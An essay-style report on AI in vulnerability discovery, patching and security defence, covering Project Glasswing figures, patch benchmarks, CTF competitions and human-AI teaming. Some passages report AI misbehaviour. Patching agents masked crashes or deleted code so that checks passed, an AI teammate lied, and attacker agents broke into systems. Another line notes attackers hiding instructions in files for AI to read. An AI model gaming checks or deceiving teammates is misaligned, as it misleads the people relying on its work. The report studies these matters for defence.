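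AISI got clearer results by letting an agent attack a staging copy of the platform, which was separate from the live version and held no real data. One model used under £150 in tokens to find a five-step attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's work. An attack that works in a faithful copy is good evidence that the flaw is real and exploitable, so organisations can most safely let AI confirm flaws where they have such a copy.

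Some organisations have already automated part of triage. By April 2026, Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites, was receiving 453% more vulnerability reports than before a surge that began in October 2025. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) says that its human team now uses AI agents to keep up. Ranking vulnerabilities still needs someone who knows what a system is for and what else protects it. AI can learn some of this from good documentation, but an undocumented trade-off may exist only in an engineer's memory.

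### Project Glasswing's repair record

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos models for finding flaws in important software. By May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was reporting that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Outsiders can follow only the project's open-source results. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic.

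| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled. Many of the reports were still recent in November, so some of the backlog is work in progress. In just over five months, maintainers received about 3,500 reports and released patches for about 530.

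The queue begins before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside firms had reviewed about a sixth of them. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported. It responded with *OSS Scanner* (2026), which lets maintainers choose to receive reports faster, without a person checking them first. The curl reports came this way. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers, and Anthropic recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

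VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, gives a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reporting only 217 fixes from 37,966 findings. The figure of 217 is accurate, but it counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, and KIberblick shows that these are a subset of the 629 patched flaws. The total of 37,966 also includes tens of thousands of candidates that nobody had yet reported to a maintainer, so it is a poor basis for judging how quickly maintainers fix flaws.

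The ledger's 1,654 duplicates are second copies of Anthropic's own findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), though VulnCheck also treats them as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while reports wait. VulnCheck's criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger, and curl's experience supports it. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Attackers may find most of the flaws unattractive, or defenders may have fixed many of them in time.

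The project as a whole is much larger and harder to assess. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some partners, but gives no total for patches. Companies such as Microsoft can fix their own products without appearing in the public ledger, so the repair rate could be far higher than 12%. In June, security researcher Bruce Schneier criticized the lack of detail. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* noted that almost none of the flaws had patches and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the data.

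Smaller efforts have done better. OpenEMR's maintainers, for example, patched everything AISLE disclosed to them. KIberblick, which runs its own AI search for flaws, says it checked each of the 120 flaws it reported and attached evidence, and that projects have fixed 80% of them. These are developers' accounts of their own tools, and the projects may have been easier to work with. But the results suggest maintainers can fix most of what they receive when the reports are checked beforehand and arrive in manageable numbers.

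### Writing and testing a patch

AI can write many correct patches without human help. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 250 tasks. For each task, the researchers inserted new vulnerabilities into a real open-source program so that the agent could not copy a published fix. They told the agent what the program did and what kind of attacker it faced, but not what the flaw was, where it was, or how many places needed repair. A patch counted as correct only if it blocked the researchers' exploits and the program still passed its functional tests.

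Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 67% of single attempts, at an average cost of $1.85. With four attempts per task, it passed at least once on 79% of tasks. The three leading agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks (90%), and 20 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed on 58% of single attempts, at four cents each. Organisations can therefore afford to have AI routinely look for and repair flaws.

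The higher figures are less useful than they look for deciding whether to remove the human reviewer, because the researchers had hidden tests that identified the successful attempt. Without such tests, a maintainer with four different patches has to work out which one, if any, is correct, and could easily choose a bad one.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading it can be to test a patch only against the original crash. The researchers gave 11 agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, each with an input that made the program crash. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks. When tested with related inputs that exploited the same flaw, 81.7% of the patches held, and only 59.2% also kept the program working as it should. The researchers chose flaws whose cause was somewhere other than the crash site, so the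 success rate on ordinary flaws may be higher. Newer models may also do better.

In about half of this agent's failed patches that stopped the crash, the agent had added a check near the crash and left the cause in place. In one case that motivated the study, a fault in the compiler for the Ruby programming language made a program crash later, in another component. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped that crash, but the compiler kept producing bad instructions and similar operations could still crash. Another agent removed a crash in a network-monitoring program by deleting the block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

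Raising the computing budget from $5 to $25 a task improved the best agent's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%. The researchers' checks were thorough, but a manual review found that about 7% of the Codex patches that passed them still left part of the cause unfixed.

AI could also take over more of the testing. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) runs the original program and the patched one on harmless inputs that reach the changed code. Any difference in behaviour may mean that the patch has broken something. This method doesn't need a reference patch, which a maintainer would not have. But sometimes the original behaviour was wrong and a correct patch should change it, as in the Ruby case. Someone then has to know what the program was supposed to do. Software could work this out more often from a detailed specification, but many programs don't have one.

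At curl, some of Anthropic's proposed patches were almost exactly what the maintainers needed. Stenberg says that more commonly a person had to analyse the report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open about two weeks after the reports arrived. For now, it makes sense to let AI draft patches and run the tests while a person who knows the program decides what to release. The case for human approval is weaker when the change is small, the program has thorough tests, and the update is easy to undo.

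### Deploying the patch and checking that it worked

Organisations deploy patches slowly for reasons that have little to do with writing code. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that organisations take an average of 243 days to patch a vulnerability. Healey also reports that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack using it has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years. The two figures don't describe the same set of flaws, but they indicate that attackers can now move much faster than most organisations install updates.

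The number of updates is also rising. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) counts 169 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly release for April and 622 in July. These totals may not be fully comparable, since only 208 of the 571 in June's release were in Microsoft's own products. A hospital that tests each update against its patient records system would have far more testing to do, but skipping the tests is risky. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence had attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws found by AI.

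AI can help find affected machines, test an update on a copy of the system and prepare a way to reverse it. People still arrange when a hospital ward can do without its computers, and someone with authority has to decide whether to interrupt work now or accept the risk of waiting. Cloud services avoid much of this delay because the company that writes the patch also runs the servers.

Verifying a fix after deployment is easier to automate. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* recommends having AI agents try exploits repeatedly against a realistic copy of the software, both to remove false positives and to confirm fixes. The agent that demonstrated a flaw could retry its attack and variants of it, which would catch many incomplete patches. But this might not reveal that a patch has stopped a nurse from printing prescriptions, so staff who use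 the system need to help check the patch until the tests cover their work.

### Whether flaws will run out

All of this assumes a steady supply of vulnerabilities, but Easterly, the former CISA head, expects it to shrink. "We don't actually have a cybersecurity problem; we have a software quality problem," she told a conference, according to FIA's *Easterly* (2025). She argues that attackers succeed mostly because companies sell defective software, often with kinds of flaws that developers have known how to avoid for decades, such as OpenEMR's SQL injection flaw. AI makes it affordable to repair the old code beneath critical infrastructure, and legal liability would give companies a reason to do it.

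In another talk she went further and predicted that AI would lead to "the end of cybersecurity", by which she meant that breaches would become uncommon. SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete* reports that her prediction depends on people building, deploying and governing the technology securely. She expects attackers to use AI too.

A simple model helps to separate two parts of this claim. Let *N* be the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities in some body of software, *a* the number that developers add each year, and *d* the share of the stock that defenders find and repair each year. Then

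*N*(next year) = *N* − *dN* + *a*

The stock stops changing when *dN* equals *a*. Suppose a body of software starts with 10,000 flaws, developers add 1,000 a year, and defenders repair 10% a year. They make 1,000 repairs a year, so the stock stays level. If AI raises the repair rate to 50%, they make 5,000 repairs in the first year, then 3,000, 2,000 and 1,500 in the next three. Annual repairs gradually return to 1,000 as the stock settles at 2,000.

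In this model, better discovery makes the software much safer but leaves the long-run amount of repair work unchanged. The work shrinks only if developers add fewer new flaws. The model assumes that maintainers can manage the surge in repairs in the first few years, which Glasswing's backlog makes doubtful.

Tony Anscombe makes the optimistic case on WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET. He argues that discovery of flaws may peak as AI works through thirty years of old software, and that developers can use the same models to remove flaws before releasing new software. Repairs before release still take work, but much less, because customers such as hospitals don't have to install them. In this scenario, the model's *a* falls.

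curl offers some support for this. It has had years of expert attention, and a scan by one of the strongest AI companies produced five low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg is considering whether to leave the scanning programme if the findings remain so trivial. Other software has not reached that point. WeLiveSecurity describes a team at Arizona State University that found about 1,000 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Better workflows and training had raised the total from around 300, and the team could not write reports and proposed fixes fast enough to keep up. Some of the increase in discoveries therefore comes from better searching, which makes it hard to tell from a falling count alone that a program is nearly free of flaws.

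Wordfence doubts that vulnerabilities will disappear. Very capable developers still write bugs, and AI models probably will too. Better models may also discover new classes of flaw. The Hacker News notes evidence that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. Whether *a* falls will depend on how much AI-written code companies release and how carefully they check it.

### A hard transition

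Schneier writes in Schneier on Security that defenders will come out ahead "eventually, probably", after what may be a few years of constant hacks. He bases this forecast on how easily people can verify and patch different systems. Phones, browsers and large internet services are updated often, so their makers can benefit from AI quickly. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are much harder to update. In complicated cloud systems, even confirming that a suspected flaw is real can be difficult.

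Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, agrees about the transition but is less confident about what follows. He led an investment bank's response to the computer worms of the early 2000s. In 2003 one of them, SQL Slammer, scanned more than 90% of the internet in under ten minutes and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. The bank had to disconnect from the internet for a week while it patched. Healey expects AI to bring back this kind of problem, with so many usable flaws that attackers rarely need to deceive anyone.

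His history also bears on what happens if flaws become scarce. Microsoft halted work on new Windows features for two months and retrained 8,500 staff to write secure software, and system-wide vulnerability fell. Over the same period, professional criminals and intelligence agencies became more active, deception became more important, and the modern security industry grew, so security work changed but did not shrink. This is only one precedent, and the growth of the internet partly explains it, but it counts against the assumption that better software leaves defenders with little to do.

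Healey thinks that AI-driven defence would first benefit rich organisations and the customers of large technology platforms, and that broader success would require more cooperation than defenders have ever managed. On both his account and Schneier's, an organisation that cut its repair staff now because it expected safer software later would be cutting them when the repair load is highest.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

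The best evidence for Easterly's view comes from mathematics. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with a company called Theorem, and in some cases Claude first patched bugs it found. Each step in a formal proof follows from the last by fixed rules, so a computer can check the whole proof. People have written such proofs before, but verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

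A proof covers every input within its stated range, including those that the patch tests miss because nobody thought to try them. If developers routinely asked AI to prove such properties before releasing code, whole classes of flaw could disappear from new software and *a* would fall. Reviewers would not need to reread the code for errors that the proofs rule out.

Each proof rules out only certain flaws under certain conditions. One set of proofs covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips. It establishes that the programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run a single thread. A proof like this would not have ruled out OpenEMR's SQL injection flaw, which was not a memory error.

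In the catalogue that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used, memory and resource errors account for 135 of the 694 weakness types that fit their ten classes. Others involve access control, logins or faulty business rules. For these, a proof first needs an exact statement of who should be allowed to do what. AI can draft that statement, but someone at the hospital has to confirm that it matches the access patients and staff should have to the records.

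### Old devices and attacks that need no software flaw

Some equipment will stay vulnerable however good AI becomes at writing patches. Its maker may have gone out of business, the device may be unable to receive updates, or changing it may be unsafe. Healey lists industrial control systems, medical devices, old hospital hardware, satellites and home routers among the systems that ordinary corporate defences don't cover. AI may add to the danger by finding unfixable flaws in these systems.

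Schneier on Security recommends placing such devices behind restrictive, constantly updated firewalls and giving each component only the access it needs. A hospital, for example, would separate an old scanner from the internet but still let it send images to doctors. Staff have to maintain these barriers, watch for ways around them and eventually replace the scanner. AI can help design and monitor the barriers, but the work continues for as long as the hospital uses the device.

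Many attacks don't depend on a programming error. A criminal can persuade an employee to give up a password or approve a payment, and the system then works as designed. Easterly herself warned that phishing emails are now nearly flawless, according to FIA. Repairing old code doesn't stop these attacks, although better login methods and payment checks can limit the damage.

Organisations also create vulnerabilities when they connect and configure sound products. In the UK pilot, the comment that could run code exploited a department's own automation, and the five-step attack on AISI's platform exploited a mistake in how the institute had isolated its users. A supplier cannot remove such flaws, because they don't exist until a customer sets the system up. Each new service, permission or connection can introduce another, so even an organisation that buys only flawless software will need to keep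 checking its own systems.

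## Testing whether human judgment still improves the result

Many security professionals accept that AI will find more flaws than they do, but they expect to remain better at adversarial judgment, the ability to make good decisions against an intelligent opponent. This claim is hard to test because adversarial judgment involves several skills. A fair test would use cases whose correct answers the testers already know, and give the same cases to AI alone, to people alone and to people working with AI.

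### What adversarial judgment includes

Reading intent means working out what an attacker wants and will do next. An intruder who copies a hospital's staff rota may be planning to demand a ransom on a weekend when few staff are working, or may be looking for one particular doctor. To test this skill, an organisation can hire attackers, have them write down their goals in advance, and pause the exercise at fixed points to ask each defender what will happen next.

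Business context is knowledge of what an organisation does, which losses would hurt it most, and how someone could abuse its ordinary procedures. A refund system may run exactly as its programmers designed it and still let a customer collect twice. Testers can plant flaws like this in a copy of a real system. They should give the AI the same documents that staff have and let it question the same colleagues. If the AI does as well as the staff under those conditions, the staff's advantage was access to information, and the organisation could remove that advantage by writing more down.

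Defenders also have to recognise deception. An attacker can leave false clues in the logs, forge a message from a manager, or hide instructions in a file for an AI to read. A test needs both genuine and doctored evidence, because a defender who distrusted everything would catch every trick but also reject the genuine evidence. AI can deceive people too. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI teammate that lied lowered its team's score over successive rounds.

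Finally, people may do better than AI on unusual systems, such as a discontinued scanner with its own network protocol, because AI models have seen little about them in training. To test this, testers would choose a system with no public documentation and give people and AI the same manual and the same amount of time. They should repeat the test after both have had a week to practise, since an advantage that disappears in a week isn't a good reason to keep a job.

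### Ptacek's argument and the replies

Thomas Ptacek spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026), he argues that AI agents are about to take over most of that work.

He argues that a shortage of experts has protected a lot of software. The best researchers concentrate on prestigious and valuable targets such as browsers, so few of them look at the routers, printers and databases in a regional hospital. AI makes expert attention plentiful, which lets attackers aim at everything. The security blogger Jericho, in *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, replies that most attackers never needed elite research. Penetration testers still regularly take over Windows networks with old methods, and a browser's layers of protection don't protect a hospital whose public website has an SQL injection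 flaw.

Ptacek next argues that the work suits AI unusually well. Models have learned the published classes of bug and much about how large programs fit together. Finding a vulnerability mostly means matching code to a known kind of bug and then working out whether an attacker can reach it. Running an exploit shows whether it works, so an agent can keep trying until one does. A researcher whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows objected that experts have never documented many of their techniques, and that AI may not be able to reinvent them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top, but he says that most exploit development isn't new science and that his own most important findings tended to be boring.

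Ptacek also argues that scale can replace specialist methods. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described to him a short script that goes through a project file by file and asks Claude to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. A second run asks Claude to verify each report. Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%, and says the method found a serious SQL injection flaw in Ghost, a popular publishing system. A friend of his at a large software company expects that layered defences will keep exploits hard to write, and that people who use program analysis tools and formal methods will get the best results. Jericho doubts that simple prompts are enough, having once asked ChatGPT to find a basic class of bug and received only invented ones, some in files that didn't exist.

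That test was a couple of years old when Jericho described it, and later results mostly support Ptacek. Outside reviewers have confirmed 94% of the Anthropic findings they checked. The objection about layered defences has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra did not beat any fully hardened product in Irregular's tests. The UK government's teams also found that their results improved with a structured process and expert help, neither of which a 15-minute script would provide.

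Other replies accept the forecast but dispute its importance. The Reformed Analyst, a newsletter whose author writes marketing and documentation for security vendors, argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck because companies already had more findings than they could use. Human effort therefore moves to validating flaws and deciding which matter. This argument is compatible with Ptacek's conclusion, because the craft of finding flaws could end while other security work continued. Its author also expects AI to take over more of the validation as products become reliable.

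Jericho adds that AI software is itself full of vulnerabilities. Researchers disclosed 265 in OpenClaw, an AI agent program, in 69 days. That gives security staff more flaws to deal with, but an AI can look for them as readily as a person can.

Ptacek's reasoning is most convincing where a program can check the answer, for example by running an exploit to see whether it works. It gives good reason to expect AI to take over most of the work of searching code for vulnerabilities. It gives much less reason to expect the same for work that depends on business context or intent, because no program can check whether a company meant to let customers combine two discounts, or why an intruder has stopped being active.

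### Skill on top of shared tools

Aybars Tuncdogan makes nearly the opposite argument in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, the London defence think tank. When hacking tools such as Metasploit and sqlmap became widely available in the 2000s, they became standard for both attackers and defenders, and human skill still determined which side did better. Tuncdogan expects the same from AI. If both sides can find the same flaws, the advantage will go to whoever is better at the work that hasn't been automated. His examples are niche skills, operations involving physical equipment, and insider threats.

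The argument holds if both sides have equal tools and people still add something to them. AI's contribution then cancels out, and the sides differ only in what their people add. But if people add nothing, the contest depends on who has more computing power, better access to models or fewer old systems to protect. Metasploit left a person to choose the target and plan the attack, while the models in the Zero Energy test did all of that planning themselves. The Metasploit precedent is therefore weaker evidence for the value of human skill than it would have been a few years ago.

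### Shared blind spots

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay independent researchers for the vulnerabilities they report. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that organisations relying on the same few models will all miss the same flaws, and that capable attackers will look for those flaws. She says that running one model a hundred times produces variations of one kind, while thousands of researchers start from ideas that no model shares. HackerOne's business depends on companies paying those researchers, and she gives no data on how often different models miss the same flaws.

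The mechanism is real, though, and a small calculation shows how much it could matter. If two checkers each miss a share *m* of all flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* *m*(1 − *m*)

If two AI models each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. If the second model is replaced by a person who misses half of all flaws, but whose misses are unrelated to the first model's, the person and the model together miss 5%. So a person who is far worse than the second model at finding flaws could still be the better second checker.

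Whether real people are that independent is unknown, since a flaw that is hard for AI to find may be hard for everyone. A different kind of model or a formal proof might also provide that independence, and Sprague herself accepts "a different model, a different method or a different mind". Researchers could test people's independence by collecting flaws that people found first and counting how many of them several leading models all miss.

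In the November interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague wouldn't say how long the human advantage would last. She thinks AI is less reliable where a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as an approval step that someone can bypass. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of respondents called such flaws their fastest-growing category. Payouts to researchers rose by about a quarter in the first half of 2026, but this is weak evidence of a human edge because HackerOne also pays for valid findings that researchers made with AI.

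### A university hacking competition

In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to recover hidden strings of text called flags. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour competition on a university campus. Ninety-five people competed on 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total, and 41 of them joined the study. The researchers gave these 41 a chat assistant that used Claude models, and analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of the participants. They also ran four AI agent programs on the same challenges with no human help. They tested each agent with three of the same Claude models and allowed it up to three attempts at each challenge.

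The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model charges. The next best agent would have come third.

Participants had expected to work with the AI step by step, but they often pasted in a whole challenge and asked for the solution. They typically ran the commands it suggested and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these players were mainly passing messages between the AI and the computer. People in that role add little besides delay, which helps to explain why an agent with the same model could beat most teams. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the agents could install and run tools that a chat assistant could not.

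Some people did improve the result. Participants with more experience of using AI for security succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. The strongest participants also knew the subject. One high-scoring team told the assistant that a delay in a server's replies looked deliberate, a small example of inferring an opponent's intent, in this case the puzzle designer's.

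After the competition, the developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and intervening. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the event. In one, the agent had kept trying to launch a program that needed a screen, though the machine had none. A person used judgment in telling it to abandon that approach and study the code instead. The person also prompted it to read more of the program and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, which required only access to the file.

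This rerun is decent evidence that an expert could help an agent built on a 2025 model solve challenges it had failed alone. It doesn't establish how large the benefit was, because the developers already knew which challenges the agent had failed and didn't report giving it the same extra time without the expert. A newer model might also detect sooner that it was stuck.

### Eighty people against a learning attacker

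Aref and colleagues isolated one part of adversarial judgment, anticipating an opponent's next move. They recruited 83 online workers with jobs in software and IT to defend a simulated cloud network with six parts, and analysed the results of the 80 who finished. In each of 40 rounds, the player chose one part to protect while an attacking program chose one to attack. The attack succeeded unless both chose the same part. Half the players saw the payoffs and the result of each round. The others also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker. The researchers compared both groups with two automated defenders, which were not language models but small programs that learned as they played.

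Players with the forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, and players without them protected 85.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, so the forecasts may have had no effect. In the last ten rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped making random moves, both groups of people protected slightly more on average than either program, but the study's design didn't allow a statistical test of people against programs.

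The average scores are very weak evidence of how good anyone's judgment was. If both sides chose at random, the attack would succeed in five rounds out of six, and the defender would lose an average of a sixth of the data each time it did. The defender would therefore protect 1 − 5/36, or 86.1%, and the players scored about the same. Guessing would probably have done worse against the real attacker, which learned where attacks worked, but skill can change the score only a little on this scale.

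After a successful defence, players protected the same part again 27% to 36% of the time, depending on the group. After a failure, they did so only 8% to 13% of the time, less often than the 17% expected by chance. The automated defenders did not show this pattern. Aref and colleagues note that this pattern fits theories in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains, or a simple rule of staying with whatever worked. It is a way of adapting, but an attacker who noticed it could exploit it by following a successful attack with a strike on the part the player had just been guarding.

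### Competition results in 2026

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, provides the largest comparison of people with and without AI. In November 2025, 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams tried the same 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the teams with AI solved an average of 27% of the challenges, and the human-only teams solved 16%. The company's headline figure, a solve rate 3.2 times as high, comes from averaging the ratio for each challenge, so challenges that very few human-only teams solved can raise it a lot. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with AI solved 32.

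IT Brief New Zealand reported that weaker teams using AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Teams chose whether to use AI, and none of these figures measures how AI would have performed without human oversight.

By 2026, competitors who used no AI were becoming rare near the top of capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* says that public models from GPT-5.5 onwards are better than the average player. In *ritsec 2026*, Sylvie writes that friends nearly all agreed nobody could place well in one qualifying round without AI. KalmarCTF added a "humans only" scoreboard but relied on teams to police themselves.

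At the San Francisco contest BSidesSF in 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). In 2026, 16 of 688 teams reached the maximum score. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, says first place went to Veria Labs, whose system ran several AI models on each challenge at once and passed useful discoveries between them. With so many perfect scores, the contest could no longer measure differences among its best teams, so it cannot show whether a person still helped. Include Security also warns that AI's success in these competitions carries over less well to professional security assessments.

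Hack The Box's own 2026 event has a similar limitation. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agent accounts, but the company acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the high scores. Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, although players could also have used AI through their own accounts.

AI competing alone has done worse against stronger opponents. In July, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the final of Codegate, a major contest in Seoul. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won. This supports the value of people working with AI more than the value of people working without it.

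The test closest to real defence was the US collegiate championship in April 2026. Ten student teams and one team of AI agents spent two days defending networks against professional attackers. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the AI team came seventh out of 11. It had as many as 32 agents, while each student team had eight people. The comparison was imperfect because two of the attackers concentrated on the AI team while the others attacked the students.

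The attackers also used AI, with mixed results. One attacker's agent began installing malicious software on his own computer to see what the software did. While its user was at lunch, another agent found a newly installed program, looked up the default password, broke in and shared the password with other agents. Both attackers thought the agents needed expert direction.

These results suggest that in the spring and summer of 2026, skilled people working with AI could still beat AI alone. They are weaker evidence about the end of the year, because both Codegate and the collegiate championship took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

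### From actor to supervisor

*Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) predicts a steadily smaller part for people and describes them moving from actor to operator and then to supervisor. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security tools, and the three stages follow systems that they or their collaborators helped to build.

In 2023, PentestGPT advised a person, who typed the commands and checked the results. In 2025, a system called CAI ran the commands itself and made human oversight optional. On 54 challenges, it took about an eleventh of the total time people needed, but on the hardest tier it took 4 hours 47 minutes, while people took 3 hours 5 minutes. The 2026 system, G-CTR, adds game theory. It maps possible attack paths, calculates a strategy for each side such that neither could do better by changing only its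 own, and adds the result to the AI's instructions. In 44 tests on simulated networks, this raised the success rate from 20.0% to 42.9%.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that such systems reason about strategy better than people do, but the 44 tests compared AI with and without the calculation, and no human strategist took part. The method also assumes a rational opponent instead of modeling a particular one, so it might serve a hospital badly against a teenage attacker who wants attention more than money.

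The paper is more persuasive about supervisors, who may be unable to tell a brilliant move from a mistake if the AI plans faster and better than they do.

### When overruling the AI helps

An organisation can check whether its reviewers have this problem. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer overrides 40 of the decisions. With only two possible answers, every override either fixes an error or creates one. If 15 overrides fix errors and 25 create them, the number of errors rises to 50 − 15 + 25 = 60. If 30 fix errors and 10 create them, it falls to 30.

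In general, let *E* be the number of errors before review, *n* the number of overrides and *p* the share of overrides that are right. The number of errors after review is

*E* − *pn* + (1 − *p*)*n* = *E* + *n*(1 − 2*p*)

This is lower than *E* only if *p* is more than one half, so the reviewer reduces errors only when most overrides are right. This condition is equivalent to the earlier comparison of corrected errors with wrongly overruled answers, but it is much easier to check because the organisation needs to find out the truth about 40 decisions instead of all 1,000.

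Forty overrides are too few for a firm conclusion. A reviewer whose overrides are right exactly half the time would get 15 or fewer right in about 8% of samples that size.

The rule doesn't include the AI's accuracy, but that accuracy limits how many overrides can be right. If a better model makes only 5 errors in 1,000 decisions and the reviewer still overrides 40, at least 35 of those overrides create errors.

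The threshold also changes when some errors are worse than others. If missing a real attack does 99 times as much harm as investigating a false alarm, an analyst who reopens alerts that the AI dismissed reduces harm by being right more than 1% of the time. To reduce harm by dismissing alerts that the AI flagged, the analyst has to be right more than 99% of the time. A hospital in this position could let its analysts reopen alerts freely, as long as they have time to investigate them, and require strong evidence before they close one.

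### The record of human and AI teams

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of the older evidence, covering 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them did better alone, and the losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

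The override rule helps explain this pattern. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 14% of yes-or-no decisions. That 14% consists of 4.5% where the reviewer is right and 9.5% where the AI is right, so a reviewer who overrode the AI at every disagreement would be right in only about a third of those overrides. A less accurate reviewer can still improve the result, but only if they can tell which disagreements to act on.

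Later work suggests that people find it difficult to choose when to disagree with the AI. The students who ran almost every command they received were not making that choice. Aref and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which showing people the AI's confidence helped when that confidence matched its accuracy and did harm when it didn't. The meta-analysis is a reason to run a trial but can't replace one, because it covers AI systems much weaker than today's and few of its experiments resemble a security operations centre.

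Chess has a longer record of people working with machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Writers cited that result for years as proof that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone. But chess programs kept improving, and today a player who overrules a leading one usually makes the position worse. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game ends in a draw.

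Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and an agreed definition of winning, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Searching source code for flaws is fairly similar, because an agent can run each exploit and see whether it works. AI has far fewer clear results to learn from when judging what an intruder wants or which system a hospital most needs to keep running, so people may remain useful there for longer. But the amateurs who won in 2005 also had a real advantage, and it didn't last, so an organisation whose reviewers improve on this year's model should repeat the trial when it adopts the next one.

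## Deciding who owns the risk and answers for failures

Even if AI comes to judge security risks better than any human reviewer, an organisation still has to decide who may accept a risk on its behalf and who answers for the decision if it turns out badly. "Accountability" commonly refers to four things: deciding what risk to accept, doing the work, explaining a failure, and bearing the penalty. Different people often handle each one. At the hospital that can't install its OpenEMR patch in time, an analyst estimates the danger and a board member accepts it. If an attacker got in, an investigator would reconstruct what happened, and the hospital would pay any fine.

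### What an AI could do, and what needs a legal person

AI already does much of the technical work, and nothing about accountability prevents it from doing more.

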